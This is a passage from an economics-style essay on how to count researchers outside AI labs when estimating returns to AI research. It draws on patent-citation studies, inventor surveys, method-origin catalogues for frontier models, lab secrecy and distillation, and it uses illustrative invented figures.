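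Suppose a lab has 200 researchers and there are 800 outside it. Without the outsiders, the lab would lose the equivalent of 200 researchers, 120 because it could hire fewer people and 80 because it would have fewer ideas to borrow. These numbers are invented, as are the growth rates, which are again 0.8 a year for lab staff, 0.3 for outsiders and 1.0 for software efficiency.

| What the weight includes | w | Growth of E | r |
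|---|---|---|---|
| Training and ideas | 0.25 | 0.55 | 1.82 |
| Ideas only | 0.10 | 0.66 | 1.52 |
| Nothing (labs only) | 0 | 0.80 | 1.25 |

The 120 are already in L, so the second row is correct. Counting the training twice raises r from 1.52 to 1.82, an error about as large as leaving out the outsiders, but in the opposite direction.

However, a new employee can bring knowledge that a headcount misses. If five people at a university develop a training method and one of them joins a lab, L rises by one, but the lab gains the results of five people's work. The contribution of the other four belongs in wX even though it came through hiring. So an analyst should exclude the value of the new employee's own labour from wX, but include the value of ideas the employee learned from others.

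Every lab can use the same paper at once, but a researcher who joins one lab is no longer available to the others. An analyst adding up the research of several labs should therefore count each new employee once, but can count a useful paper toward the effective research of every lab in the group.

The medical, energy and company studies do not cover today's frontier labs, but similar sudden changes could help separate the effects of hiring from those of published research in AI. If a country made it harder for foreign graduates to get work visas, its labs would lose potential employees but could still read their papers. If a government gave universities more computing power, they might publish more useful results without training many more people. A lab that slowed down after the first change but gained little from the second would probably depend on universities mainly for staff, so counting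 its own researchers would already capture most of what universities contribute.

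## What citations and inventor surveys show

Studies of funding changes can show how much firms gain from public research as a whole, but giving each outside group its own weight requires more detailed evidence. Citations in patents and papers are the obvious evidence to use, since there are millions of them and each is a dated link between a borrower and a source. However, people sometimes cite work they didn't learn from, and they don't cite everything they did learn from.

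### From a reference list to a weight

The simplest citation weight is the share of an organisation's references that go to each source:

share_ij = c_ij / Σ_k c_ik

Here c_ij is the number of references from organisation i to organisation j, and the sum covers every source that i cites. In an invented example, a lab makes 1,000 outside references, 600 to a university with 3,000 published papers and 400 to an institute with 500. The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, but the university had six times as many papers to cite. Dividing references by papers gives 0.2 per university paper and 0.8 per institute paper, so the lab cites the average institute paper four times as often.

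In an outside pool, each weight multiplies the size of the source, so the analyst needs the figure per paper. Multiplying 0.2 by 3,000 and 0.8 by 500 gives the original 600 and 400. Multiplying the shares by size instead would count the university's size twice and make its contribution appear nine times as large as the institute's, rather than one and a half times.

Citation counts also need to be adjusted for delay. A paper from last month has had no time to collect citations, so a young and fast-growing group looks less useful than it is. Researchers usually correct for this by counting only the citations that arrive within a fixed period after publication. Peri tried periods of two, six and ten years for patents and found that the geographical pattern hardly changed.

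### Neighbours and control patents

The best-known use of citations is to test whether ideas spread mainly to people nearby. In *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (1993), Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson compared the origins of US patents with the origins of the patents that cited them. A simple count of local citations would be misleading, because if half of the world's semiconductor inventors lived in one country, about half of the citations to its semiconductor patents would come from there even if distance had no effect on the spread of ideas.

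They therefore paired each citing patent with a control, a patent from the same technology class and about the same date that did not cite the original patent. If citing patents come from the original's area more often than the controls do, the difference measures localization. They started with 950 patents from 1975 and 1,450 from 1980, which had received about 10,000 citations by the end of 1989. They found that the citations were localized by country, state and metropolitan area.

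Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005), in *Patent citations and the geography of knowledge spillovers*, objected that the technology classes used to choose control patents were too broad. Suppose one class covers both printers and scanners, and most printer inventors live in the same city. A patent that cites a printer patent will probably be another printer patent from that city, while its control may be a scanner patent from somewhere else. The citations then look localized even if nobody learned anything from a neighbour. When Thompson and Fox-Kean chose controls from much narrower subclasses, the strong effects within the United States disappeared, but the effect of national borders remained.

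Their main result relied on only 2,122 controls. *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2019) repeated both designs with far larger samples, including 44,016 patents granted in 1976 and 80,495 granted in 2006. The table shows how often citing patents and controls came from the same place as the original patent.

| Year of original patent, area | Citing patents | Controls from the same broad class | Controls from the narrowest match |
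|---|---|---|---|
| 1976, country | 66.4% | 57.8% | 61.3% |
| 1976, state | 9.6% | 4.7% | 8.7% |
| 1976, metropolitan area | 8.1% | 3.5% | 7.3% |
| 2006, country | 78.0% | 52.8% | 58.1% |
| 2006, state | 18.3% | 8.1% | 12.5% |
| 2006, metropolitan area | 14.1% | 5.4% | 9.4% |

Thompson and Fox-Kean were right about the 1976 patents. With the narrowest controls, the effects within the country shrink to less than one percentage point and are no longer statistically significant. For patents from 1986, 1996 and 2006, localization still appears even with these controls. In *Localized Knowledge Spillovers and Patent Citations*, Murata, Nakajima and colleagues (2014) also found localization with fine controls, using distances instead of state and city boundaries.

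However, Kwon and colleagues could find such a narrowly matched control for only a third of the 1976 citations, and they compared those controls with all of the citing patents. If inventors in crowded subclasses tend to live in different places from other inventors, the comparison is slightly biased.

Researchers also disagree about whether distance is becoming more important. Griffith, Lee and Van Reenen (2011), in *Falling home bias in fixed effects models of patent citations*, studied how quickly patents collected citations at home and abroad. They found that the advantage of being in the same country fell between 1975 and 1999, though less so in pharmaceuticals and information technology. Kwon and colleagues found that localization rose. The findings may differ because Kwon and colleagues measured the share of citations instead of their speed and had more recent data. California accounts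 for a good part of the rise. Among patents that cite Californian ones, the Californian share rose from 16% for the 1976 group to 37% for the 2006 group, while the share among the narrowest controls rose from 13% to 23%.

I think this dispute matters less for counting researchers than it might seem to. The controls test whether being nearby helps people learn. An analyst choosing weights only needs to know how much a lab uses each group's work, whether because the group is nearby or because it studies the same problems. The more serious worry is that citations may not record use at all. Arora, Belenzon and Lee (2017) argue in *Reversed Citations and the Localization of Knowledge Spillovers* that localized citations need not mean localized flows of knowledge.

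### Who chose the citation

Patent citations serve a legal purpose, which is to distinguish an invention from what already existed, and patent examiners add many of them. Alcácer and Gittelman (2006), in *Patent Citations as a Measure of Knowledge Flows*, found that examiners had inserted two-thirds of the citations on the average US patent, and all of them on 40% of patents. According to Alcácer, Gittelman and Sampat (2009), in *Applicant and examiner citations in U.S. patents*, the examiners' share is higher in electronics, communications and computing, and depends mostly on the firm. A substantial number of firms obtained patents without listing any citations themselves. So if one firm seems to learn more from universities than another, the two may differ only in their citation habits.

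The citations that examiners add change the weights only if examiners cite a different mix of sources than inventors do. Suppose an inventor took 80% of their sources from one university and 20% from another. For every source the inventor used, an examiner adds two citations, split equally between the universities. The measured shares are then 60% and 40%, so the first university gets too little credit.

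The most direct way to check whether citations reflect spillovers is to ask inventors, as Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Michael Fogarty did in *The Meaning of Patent Citations* (2000). They asked inventors about patents that the inventors' own patents had cited, mixed with similar patents that had not been cited. Inventors knew more about the cited patents than the uncited ones, so citations carry some information. But only about a quarter of the answers indicated a fairly clear spillover, while about half indicated none and the rest were uncertain. Citations are therefore more useful for comparing large groups than for tracing any single idea.

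Some citations are more likely than others to come from the inventor. Verluise, Cristelli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the front page*, collected 49.5 million references from the body of patent documents, where the applicant describes the invention, rather than from the official list on the front page. They also surveyed US patent attorneys, who estimated that inventors supply 29–38% of the patents cited in the text, compared with 20–29% of those that applicants list for the front page. For scientific papers, the estimates are 54–57% and 50–57%. These are attorneys' recollections, but they suggest that a reference to a paper is much more likely to come from the inventor than a reference to a patent is, both in the text and on the front page.

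Verluise and colleagues also used their data to repeat a test by Benjamin Balsmeier and co-authors. The test covers 1,621 patents, each with several inventors, one of whom died between application and grant. If citations reflect knowledge that people pass on, there should be fewer of them near the dead inventor's home than near the homes of the surviving co-inventors. The invention is the same in both places, so its quality can't explain a difference.

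Within 30 miles of the dead inventor's home, front-page citations were 15–25% lower and citations in the text were 9–15% lower. Where the dead inventor had lived at least 500 miles from every co-inventor, both kinds of citation fell by roughly two-thirds or more. This is good evidence that many citations depend on someone being there to explain the work. It also fits what Lychagin and colleagues found, that spillovers fade with the distance between researchers.

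### What patents leave out

Roach and Cohen (2012), in *Lens or Prism?*, compared citations with another record of the same learning. They matched the patents of 676 industrial laboratories to a 1994 survey in which the laboratories' managers reported how they used research from universities and government laboratories. Their model of the errors amounts to:

measured flow = true flow + padding − omissions + random noise

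Padding is citations that a firm includes for reasons other than having learned from the cited work, such as making a patent harder to challenge in court. Omissions are things a firm learned but didn't cite. Economists had usually assumed that only random noise mattered, which would make the estimated benefit of outside research too small, but in a predictable way. Omissions are worse because they tend to be largest where firms learn most. Padding varies with a firm's legal strategy.

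Roach and Cohen found that citations matched managers' reports fairly well when firms learned from publications, or when public research prompted a new project. Citations missed what firms learned through consulting and joint research with academics, and what they used in their own basic research. They also did not fully capture how firms used public research to solve technical problems in existing projects. In an illustrative calculation, measuring learning by patent citations substantially underestimated how much public research contributed to firms' innovation. References to journals and conferences were more accurate than references to patents.

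Torrisi and co-authors similarly compared citations with inventors' assessments of learning between companies, and again found sizeable errors that suggested strategic reasons for citing. Patent citations would probably give an AI lab weights that are too low for universities and unreliable for rivals.

### How ideas spread and go out of date

An idea is of little use to others before they hear of it, and of less use once something better replaces it. Caballero and Jaffe (1993), in *How High are the Giants' Shoulders*, built a model that gives these two processes separate rates. In simplified form, the chance that a new patent cites one of age a is proportional to:

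e^(−q·a) · (1 − e^(−v·a))

The first part is the share of the idea's usefulness that remains, which falls at the rate q. In the full model, q depends on how fast newer ideas arrive, because they make an old one obsolete. The second part is the share of inventors the idea has reached, which rises towards 1 at a speed set by v. Citations therefore rise for a few years and then decline.

Caballero and Jaffe estimated that ideas take an average of one to two years to spread. The rate of obsolescence rose from about 3% a year early in the twentieth century to about 12% in 1990. If the average delay is a year and a half, citations peak after 4.7 years at the earlier rate and 2.8 years at the 1990 rate. After twenty years, an idea keeps 55% of its usefulness at the earlier rate and 9% at the 1990 rate.

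As with depreciation, a constant rate of obsolescence doesn't affect r when research grows steadily, but a rising one does. Suppose the number of outside researchers grows at 0.3 a year. Once the stock of usable ideas has adjusted, it is about 28% smaller with obsolescence at 12% than at 3%. If that rise in obsolescence took most of a century, it would barely change the stock's annual growth. If it took five years, the stock would grow at about 0.23 a year instead of 0.3, and an analyst who counted only people would overstate the growth of outside research. That could happen in AI if new methods displaced old ones faster every year.

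Caballero and Jaffe also found that older ideas contributed less and less to new ones over the century, even after accounting for their age. They note that this is consistent with firms getting less from each unit of their own research. This finding is another reason not to assume that w stays constant.

Peri estimates that most of the 12% of an average region's knowledge that leaves the country also leaves the language area. Outside that area, each further 1,000 km removes only 3% of what is left, so 7.5% of the region's knowledge still reaches places 10,000 km away.

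These averages are too low for computing, where nearly 40% of knowledge leaves the region, almost twice the usual share, and 25% gets beyond both the country and the language area. They are also too low for the twenty regions that spend most on research, where at least 56% of the knowledge produced crosses a regional border and 25% travels 10,000 km. AI research belongs to computing, and much of it takes place in leading regions, so outsiders in other countries probably deserve more weight than Peri's averages suggest. But Peri's citations include those that examiners added. Verluise and colleagues found that examiners cite more distant patents than applicants do, so Peri may overstate how far inventors' knowledge travels.

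### Networks of fields

With enough citations, one can draw up a table that shows how much every field uses every other. Daron Acemoglu, Ufuk Akcigit and William Kerr did this for US patents in *Innovation network* (2016). For each pair of fields they calculated how many citations a patent in field k receives from field j after a given number of years. They then used these rates to predict patenting in field j:

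expected patents in j = Σ_k Σ_a f_jk(a) · N_k(t − a)

N_k(t − a) is the number of patents in field k that were a years old at time t, and f_jk(a) is the rate at which field j cites them at that age. If many patents appeared five years ago in a field that j often cites after five years, the formula predicts a lot of patenting in j now. Acemoglu and colleagues found that a network built from earlier patents helped to predict patenting after 1995. Because it used earlier data, the network couldn't just reflect who cited whom during the later boom. But related fields may react to the same shocks, so the predictions don't prove that one field learned from another.

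In *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* (2021), Ernest Liu and Song Ma used a similar network to ask where a society should spend its research money. Their answer depends on indirect links, which the invented citation shares below illustrate. Each row shows where a field's references go.

| Citing field | Language | Vision | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Vision | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
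| Theory | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Language researchers give theory only a tenth of their references, but they also cite vision papers, which rely heavily on theory. Multiplying the table by itself traces the links back two steps and raises theory's share of language research to 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.25. Following the links further back would keep raising it until theory got all the credit. Liu and Ma avoid this by discounting later steps, because their benefits take longer to arrive. The more a society cares about the future, the more it should spend on fields like theory in this example.

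Ordinary citation weights count only direct citations, so they understate the influence of groups whose ideas reach a lab through other researchers' work. An analyst who credits theorists for ideas that reach the lab through computer vision research has to give vision researchers correspondingly less credit, to avoid counting the same influence twice.

### Citations in machine learning

Machine learning researchers publish many of their results as papers. Patent examiners don't add references to these, so paper citations avoid the largest known source of error in patent citations. They can still be padded, since authors may cite a dozen papers just to show that they know the field or to satisfy a reviewer.

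Citations suggest that research on natural language processing has become more inward-looking. In *We are Who We Cite* (2023), Jan Philip Wahle and colleagues calculated an index of how widely papers in the field spread their references across other fields. It fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. Less than 8% of the references went to linguistics and less than 3% to mathematics or psychology, while computer science dominated. Taken at face value, this means that an analyst who includes outside researchers in the count for a language lab should give most fields beyond computer science a small weight. But the result covers language research in general, and labs that build frontier models may use different sources.

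Secrecy is a bigger problem than padding for those labs. Suppose a lab has 200 researchers, uses outside research equivalent to the work of another 200, and publishes 100 papers a year. Each paper has 40 references, 24 of them to outside work. The lab then gradually stops publishing, but its staff read and use as much outside research as before.

| Year | Papers | References to outsiders | Outsiders' share of references | Outside research really used |
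|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2,400 | 60% | 200 |
| 2 | 50 | 1,200 | 60% | 200 |
| 3 | 10 | 240 | 60% | 200 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 200 |

An analyst who measured outside research by the number of references would report that it had fallen to zero and that effective research had halved from 400 to 200. Shares work better for a while, staying at 60% until the last paper appears, after which they can't be calculated. Even in year 3 they are based on only ten papers, and a lab that publishes so little probably chooses those ten for a reason, such as their lack of commercial value.

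The error also affects the estimate of r. Suppose that lab staff grow at 0.8 a year, usable outside research at 0.3 and software efficiency at 1.0. From year 1 to year 4, effective research actually grows at an average of 0.64 a year, which gives an r of 1.57. An analyst to whom outside research appears to vanish reports growth of 0.57 and an r of 1.76.

Reference lists also miss much of what an open lab uses. Engineers can build on a public code library, or study a model whose weights anyone can download, without writing a paper. They can hear at a conference that a method didn't work and save a month of work. Roach and Cohen's results for consulting suggest that such private exchanges matter, and the test with the dead inventors suggests that personal contact does too.

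Other ideas go uncited because everybody knows them. A researcher who trains a neural network by backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each connection contributed to an error, rarely cites the people who developed it. Caballero and Jaffe's function cannot distinguish this from obsolescence, because citations fall as the idea ages even if it is more widely used than ever. Citation weights therefore favour recent refinements over the older work they depend on, and probably exaggerate how fast knowledge in the field goes out of date.

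An analyst could fix the weights at their values from the years when a lab still published, but these would become less accurate as the lab's research changed. Adapting the inventor survey would be better. The analyst could show researchers at the lab a list of outside papers, code releases and models, mixed with similar ones they are unlikely to have used, and ask which had changed their work. Labs might refuse to let staff answer, since the answers could reveal their methods. They would have less reason to refuse if the survey reported only totals for broad groups, such as universities and open-source developers, and the analyst needs only those totals to set the weights.

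## Where the methods in frontier AI models came from

A survey of researchers would be the best way to learn what a closed lab takes from outside. Labs that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, already leave a partial record. They usually publish technical reports that name the methods in each model and cite the papers behind them, so readers can look up who had each idea and when.

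### Eight methods and their origins

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes a model that the lab places three to six months behind the frontier on reasoning. The model is a Transformer, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all current language models use. The report also credits outside papers for the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network during training), the method of tracking word order, and several details of the attention mechanism, which lets the model use earlier text.

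The table traces eight methods that DeepSeek and other developers have used. The gaps are upper limits, because a closed lab may have used a method earlier without telling anyone.

| Method | First described | Authors' employer | Later use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual connections | December 2015 | Microsoft | Google's first Transformer (June 2017) | 18 months |
| Sparse mixture of experts | January 2017 | Google | Google's GShard (June 2020) | 41 months |
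| Rotary position embedding | February 2021 | Zhuiyi Technology | Google's PaLM (April 2022) | 14 months |
| Direct preference optimisation | May 2023 | Stanford | Meta's Llama 3 (July 2024) | 14 months |
| Group relative policy optimisation | February 2024 | DeepSeek | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math (September 2024) | 7 months |
| Multi-head latent attention | May 2024 | DeepSeek | Moonshot's Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 14 months |
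| Hyper-connections | September 2024 | ByteDance | DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | under 2 years |
| Muon optimiser | Late 2024 | Various, outside the frontier labs | Moonshot's Kimi K2 (July 2025) | under 1 year |

A mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks, which saves computing power. In preference training, a model learns from people's choices between answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described the original form in 2017, and direct preference optimisation is a simpler one. Group relative policy optimisation is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. It suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check which answers are right.

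Most of these ideas took between seven months and two years to reach a large model, much less than the decade or more that medical research often takes to reach a patent. These examples aren't a random sample, so they can't show what share of a lab's methods comes from outside.

Labs also borrow from each other. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on Moonshot's model, reports that Kimi K2 kept DeepSeek's latent attention but cut the number of attention heads from 128 to 64 so that long tasks would need less computation. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a Chinese survey, places DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 in one main line of designs, although they differ in details such as how they balance work among the experts.

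### What systematic lists show

Estimating the share of methods that came from each source requires a list compiled by a fixed rule. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 methods used to pretrain Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they build on. Barnett selected methods because the developers used them, not because they were highly cited, and recorded when each first appeared and whether it came from industry or academia.

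The next table counts these methods by origin. Five methods appear in both columns because both models use them. Barnett identifies five methods as DeepSeek's own, and the figure for Meta is based on where the papers' authors worked.

| Source of method | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer itself | 5 | 4 |
| Other companies | 9 | 14 |
| Universities | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 17 | 24 |

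About 70% of the methods in DeepSeek-V3 and over 80% of those in Llama 3 came from outside the developer. Barnett notes that developers are more likely to cite their own work, in which case the true outside shares could be higher. The labs-only rule seems hard to defend as a description of where these two developers got their methods.

When DeepSeek published its V3 report in December 2024, the twelve outside methods had a median age of about three years. The newest was eight months old and the oldest almost eleven years. These ages overstate how long DeepSeek took to adopt some of the methods, which were standard before the company existed. But a lab depends on outside work from many years, which supports measuring outside research as a stock instead of by the current year's headcount.

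Universities account for only seven of the 36 methods. They produced four of the ten from before 2020 and three of the 26 later ones. This suggests that a researcher at another company should count for more than one at a university, and that the gap may be growing. But the numbers are small, and Barnett assigns each paper to a single sector, even when its authors worked in both. For example, a method for running models with 8-bit numbers counts as industrial, although its lead author was also at the University of Washington.

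Barnett's list probably also understates the academic contribution because it credits only the paper that introduced a method, not the work behind it. It omits residual connections and the attention mechanism because both are part of the Transformer. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio described the attention mechanism in 2014, when all three were at universities. The list also leaves out closed models and everything that happens after pretraining, including preference training and reinforcement learning.

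Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, took methods from a survey of large language models and counted how many of the ten largest publicly documented models used each one. Google's methods, excluding DeepMind's, were adopted 55 times, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's 13 times. The list includes some post-training methods. Because the study compared companies, it excluded methods that came only from universities, such as the widely used Adam optimiser, so its figures don't measure the academic share.

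A method's origin can also be uncertain. Cottier and colleagues credit one way of stabilising a Transformer to a 2019 paper, but OpenAI's GPT-2 report cites earlier computer vision work for much the same idea. Cottier and colleagues left out weight decay, a standard way of keeping a network's connections from growing too strong, because they could trace it as far back as a statistical method from 1943.

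Given Google's lead, it matters whether an analyst counts its employees as insiders or outsiders. For OpenAI, the Google employees who developed the Transformer were outsiders. They would also be outsiders in a count that included DeepMind but not the rest of Google, whose research was organised separately until 2023, but insiders in a count that covered all of Google. A large part of what one lab borrows may thus come from people who are already in L when the count covers several labs.

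### Do small-scale ideas work at large scale?

These lists give every method equal weight, but the methods' effects differ enormously. Few researchers outside the frontier labs can test an idea on a frontier-sized model, and an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

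A method can also help large models without helping small ones. Epoch AI suggests that preference training and reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, although they became very important for GPT-4 and GPT-5. An outsider who tried such a method on a small model might give up on it.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They then trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period to measure how much computing each one saved. Most reduced the computing needed by less than half. The savings also overlapped, so all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

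Next they compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one word at a time, at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they set a more demanding target for accuracy. Extending this trend to the computing budgets of 2023, they could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold:

352 (LSTM to early Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla rule) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

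In 2022, DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule together make up 88% of the total.

The extrapolation is the weakest part of this argument. Epoch AI points out that it covers about five orders of magnitude in computing power, and the trend could easily change over that range. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, also reached a different conclusion. It allowed for the possibility that methods improve how well models scale, but the data on published models suggested that this effect was negligible. Epoch AI doubts that such data can settle the question, since there are too few good estimates of the computing used. The experiments are better evidence on this point, but only for small models.

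Even if Gundlach and colleagues are right, their result doesn't support a low weight on outsiders in general. The two most valuable changes on the list, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, came from published papers by Google and DeepMind, so both were outside ideas for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The result is a better argument against counting everyone equally, because it implies that a very small number of outsiders produced most of the value. It also suggests that progress will be uneven, so a count of outsiders over a few years may be a poor measure of it even if more researchers make big discoveries more likely.

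Discovering these ideas did not always require a frontier lab's computers. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 arithmetic operations, on a single machine with eight chips. A well-equipped university could have run them. The Chinchilla experiments took about 2,600 times as many operations, too many for such a university.

Small experiments can also mislead researchers at frontier labs. Before Chinchilla, developers could follow a rule, published by OpenAI in 2020, that put too much of the budget into larger models and too little into data. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work traced the error partly to the small size of the models in OpenAI's experiments.

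Scale-dependence affects r more directly than it affects the weight of outsiders. If a method saves more computing in larger models, measured efficiency keeps rising as labs build bigger models, even if nobody invents anything. Suppose efficiency grows at 1.0 a year and half of this comes from using existing methods at larger scale. Only 0.5 then comes from new research. With research input growing at 0.8, r is 0.63 instead of 1.25, and it halves in the same way whichever researchers the analyst counts. Cunningham and colleagues similarly conclude that better algorithms from automated research may not improve AI much until labs have enough training compute to take advantage of them.

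Better data may also explain much of the progress, as Epoch AI argues. This is another reason for caution about outsiders, since labs buy much of their data. Surge AI, a data supplier, has had more than $1 billion in revenue. Gains from buying training data or practice environments for reinforcement learning are mainly rent spillovers, which don't belong in wX.

### What it costs to find the ideas that work

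Muon and hyper-connections are recent examples of outside ideas that did work at large scale, though only after labs had changed them.

Muon began as an optimiser for small models. When Moonshot applied it to much larger ones, training could become unstable, so it added a technique that limits extreme values in the attention mechanism. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report, describes training a model with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 15.5 trillion tokens (pieces of text) without any sudden jumps in the error. DeepSeek later used Muon but solved the instability differently.

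Hyper-connections replace the single path of a residual connection with several parallel ones. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. It fixed this by restricting how the paths can mix, so that no layer can amplify the signal. DeepSeek kept a version of this design in its next model, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

In both cases the lab needed its own experts to recognise the idea, find out why it failed and fix it, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory predicts. The original inventors still saved the lab some work, but less than if the idea had worked immediately.

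Labs also spend time on ideas that never work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab tests 1,000 outside papers a year, each for one week, or 0.02 researcher-years. One hundred look promising, and a larger trial of each costs the equivalent of 0.3 researcher-years in staff and computing. Five of them work at full scale, and each would have taken the lab 20 researcher-years to discover by itself:

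Gross saving = 5 × 20 = 100 researcher-years

Cost of sorting = 1,000 × 0.02 + 100 × 0.3 = 50 researcher-years

Net saving = 50 researcher-years

If 1,000 outsiders wrote these papers, each is worth 0.05 of an insider, half the figure calculated from the gross saving. If only two or three of the promising ideas worked, the lab would gain nothing by testing them all. It would have to rely on signs of quality that are easier to check, such as the authors' earlier work.

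A developer that waits can avoid most of these costs. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers had 480 chips and three months for pretraining. They chose a proven design to reduce risk, and could see which methods had already worked in open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI. Frontier labs have fewer such examples to follow.

When DeepSeek publishes a method that it has used in a large model, other labs can skip many of the tests they would have to run on an equally good idea from a university paper. This suggests that researchers at open-weight labs should get more weight than a count of their papers would give them.

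Universities may also find it harder to contribute as experiments grow. Barnett found that the computing used to develop a new method rose about 2.5-fold a year, not counting methods that needed almost none. Computing power per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of the experiments nearly doubled annually. However, a group with only eight Nvidia H100 chips could have developed about half of the listed methods. A quarter of the methods needed almost no computing to check, because they are faster ways to get mathematically the same result. Such a method is unlikely to make a larger model less accurate, although it may save less time there.

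### Ideas flowing into and out of labs

Leading labs have become more secretive, but this affects what others learn from them much more than what they learn from others. In 2023, Cottier and colleagues excluded GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 from their list because too little was public about how OpenAI and Google had built them. By 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclosed the training code, size, amount of data or training time of several of their most resource-intensive models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

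Their staff can still read a paper on Muon or examine DeepSeek's models. A lab's own secrecy doesn't change its wX, which depends on how open everyone else is.

One lab's secrecy reduces what its rivals can learn. Suppose that 800 researchers work outside a lab, 300 of them at rival labs, and that the lab can use 20% of all outside research, equivalent to the work of 160 researchers. Over three years, the rivals become so secretive that the lab can use only 5% of their research. If the number of outside researchers stays the same, usable outside research falls to the equivalent of 115 researchers. If every outside group grows at a rate of 0.3 a year, usable outside research grows at only about 0.19 a year.

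Meanwhile, other developers have published more capable models. Stanford HAI also reports that open-weight models are more competitive than ever. In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which Kimi (2026) calls the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that training was about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2's because of new forms of attention and residual connections, among other changes. *K2-Horizon* (2026), published in November, found that the largest model in another open family beat one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a test of using software tools but was weaker at expert-level science.

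Open weights show the structure of a model but not how its developers prepared the data or which experiments failed. Even so, a frontier lab can now study models only a few months behind its own, often with a detailed report. When Google and OpenAI still published their best methods, the outside research most useful to a lab came from its strongest rivals. More of it now probably comes from Chinese labs and other open developers. It isn't clear whether the total amount of useful outside research has grown or shrunk.

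Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, spreads some knowledge from even secretive labs. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI thinks distillation may help explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. Distillation mostly helps followers, because a lab with the best model gains much less from training on the outputs of weaker ones. It is therefore a reason to expect rivals to catch up, but not to give outsiders a high weight at the frontier.

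Knowledge also spreads when employees change companies. Anthropic started in 2021 with many former OpenAI employees, and by 2023 it had trained a model that, by Cottier and colleagues' estimates, used the third-most computing ever. Keeping research unpublished does little to prevent this kind of spread. As explained earlier, though, an analyst should not count the employees' own labour again as a spillover.

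*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines how much secret methods matter by comparing the test scores of 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025. It separates the effects of computing power, general progress over time and lasting differences between developers. General progress made training 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last parts of this period, or about 3.5-fold a year. Differences between developers were also large, especially for small models. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient. At the frontier, however, computing power explained 80–90% of performance.

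Mertens and colleagues call the general progress "shared", but their method would give the same result whether labs learned from each other, learned from outsiders, or made similar discoveries separately and kept them secret. A developer with a lasting advantage may have better ideas of its own, or may just be better at using other people's. Microsoft's figure may partly reflect its Phi models, which were trained on synthetic data. The study does make it less likely that the leading labs owe their position mainly to secret methods.

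### When AI systems read the papers

AI systems could increase how much outside research a lab can use. They can search the literature, write the code for a method that a paper describes and run a first test. In terms of the earlier models, this would raise the lab's absorptive capacity without adding staff. An analyst who inferred absorptive capacity from the number of human staff would miss the increase.

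There is little public evidence on how much labs already use AI in this way, and the closest is about programming. A summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025, people working on Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed pieces of code that would normally take very high effort. A year later, they did so on about 8% of working days. If researchers have gained as much, they can probably test more outside methods than before. But the figures concern one software product, and they don't show whether the ideas in the code came from outside.

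In the sorting example, if AI reduced the work in each first test by 90%, sorting would take 32 researcher-years instead of 50. The net saving would rise from 50 to 68 researcher-years, and an outsider's value would rise from 0.05 to about 0.07 of an insider's. If this happened over two years, it would add about 0.15 a year to the growth of usable outside research, even if the number of outsiders stayed the same.

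In this example the larger trials still take 30 researcher-years, because they mostly use computing power, which AI readers don't supply. AI could help there by predicting which ideas will fail, but it would need to learn from evidence from large models. Frontier labs have the most evidence of that kind, so they may gain the most from such predictions.

A lab also has to combine the ideas it finds. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by difficulty dividing up work and combining the results. If a thousand AI readers each found a useful method, the lab would still have to discover which ones work in the same model. Gundlach and colleagues measured overlapping gains, which suggests that many methods would add less together than they did separately.

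## How current AI studies count researchers
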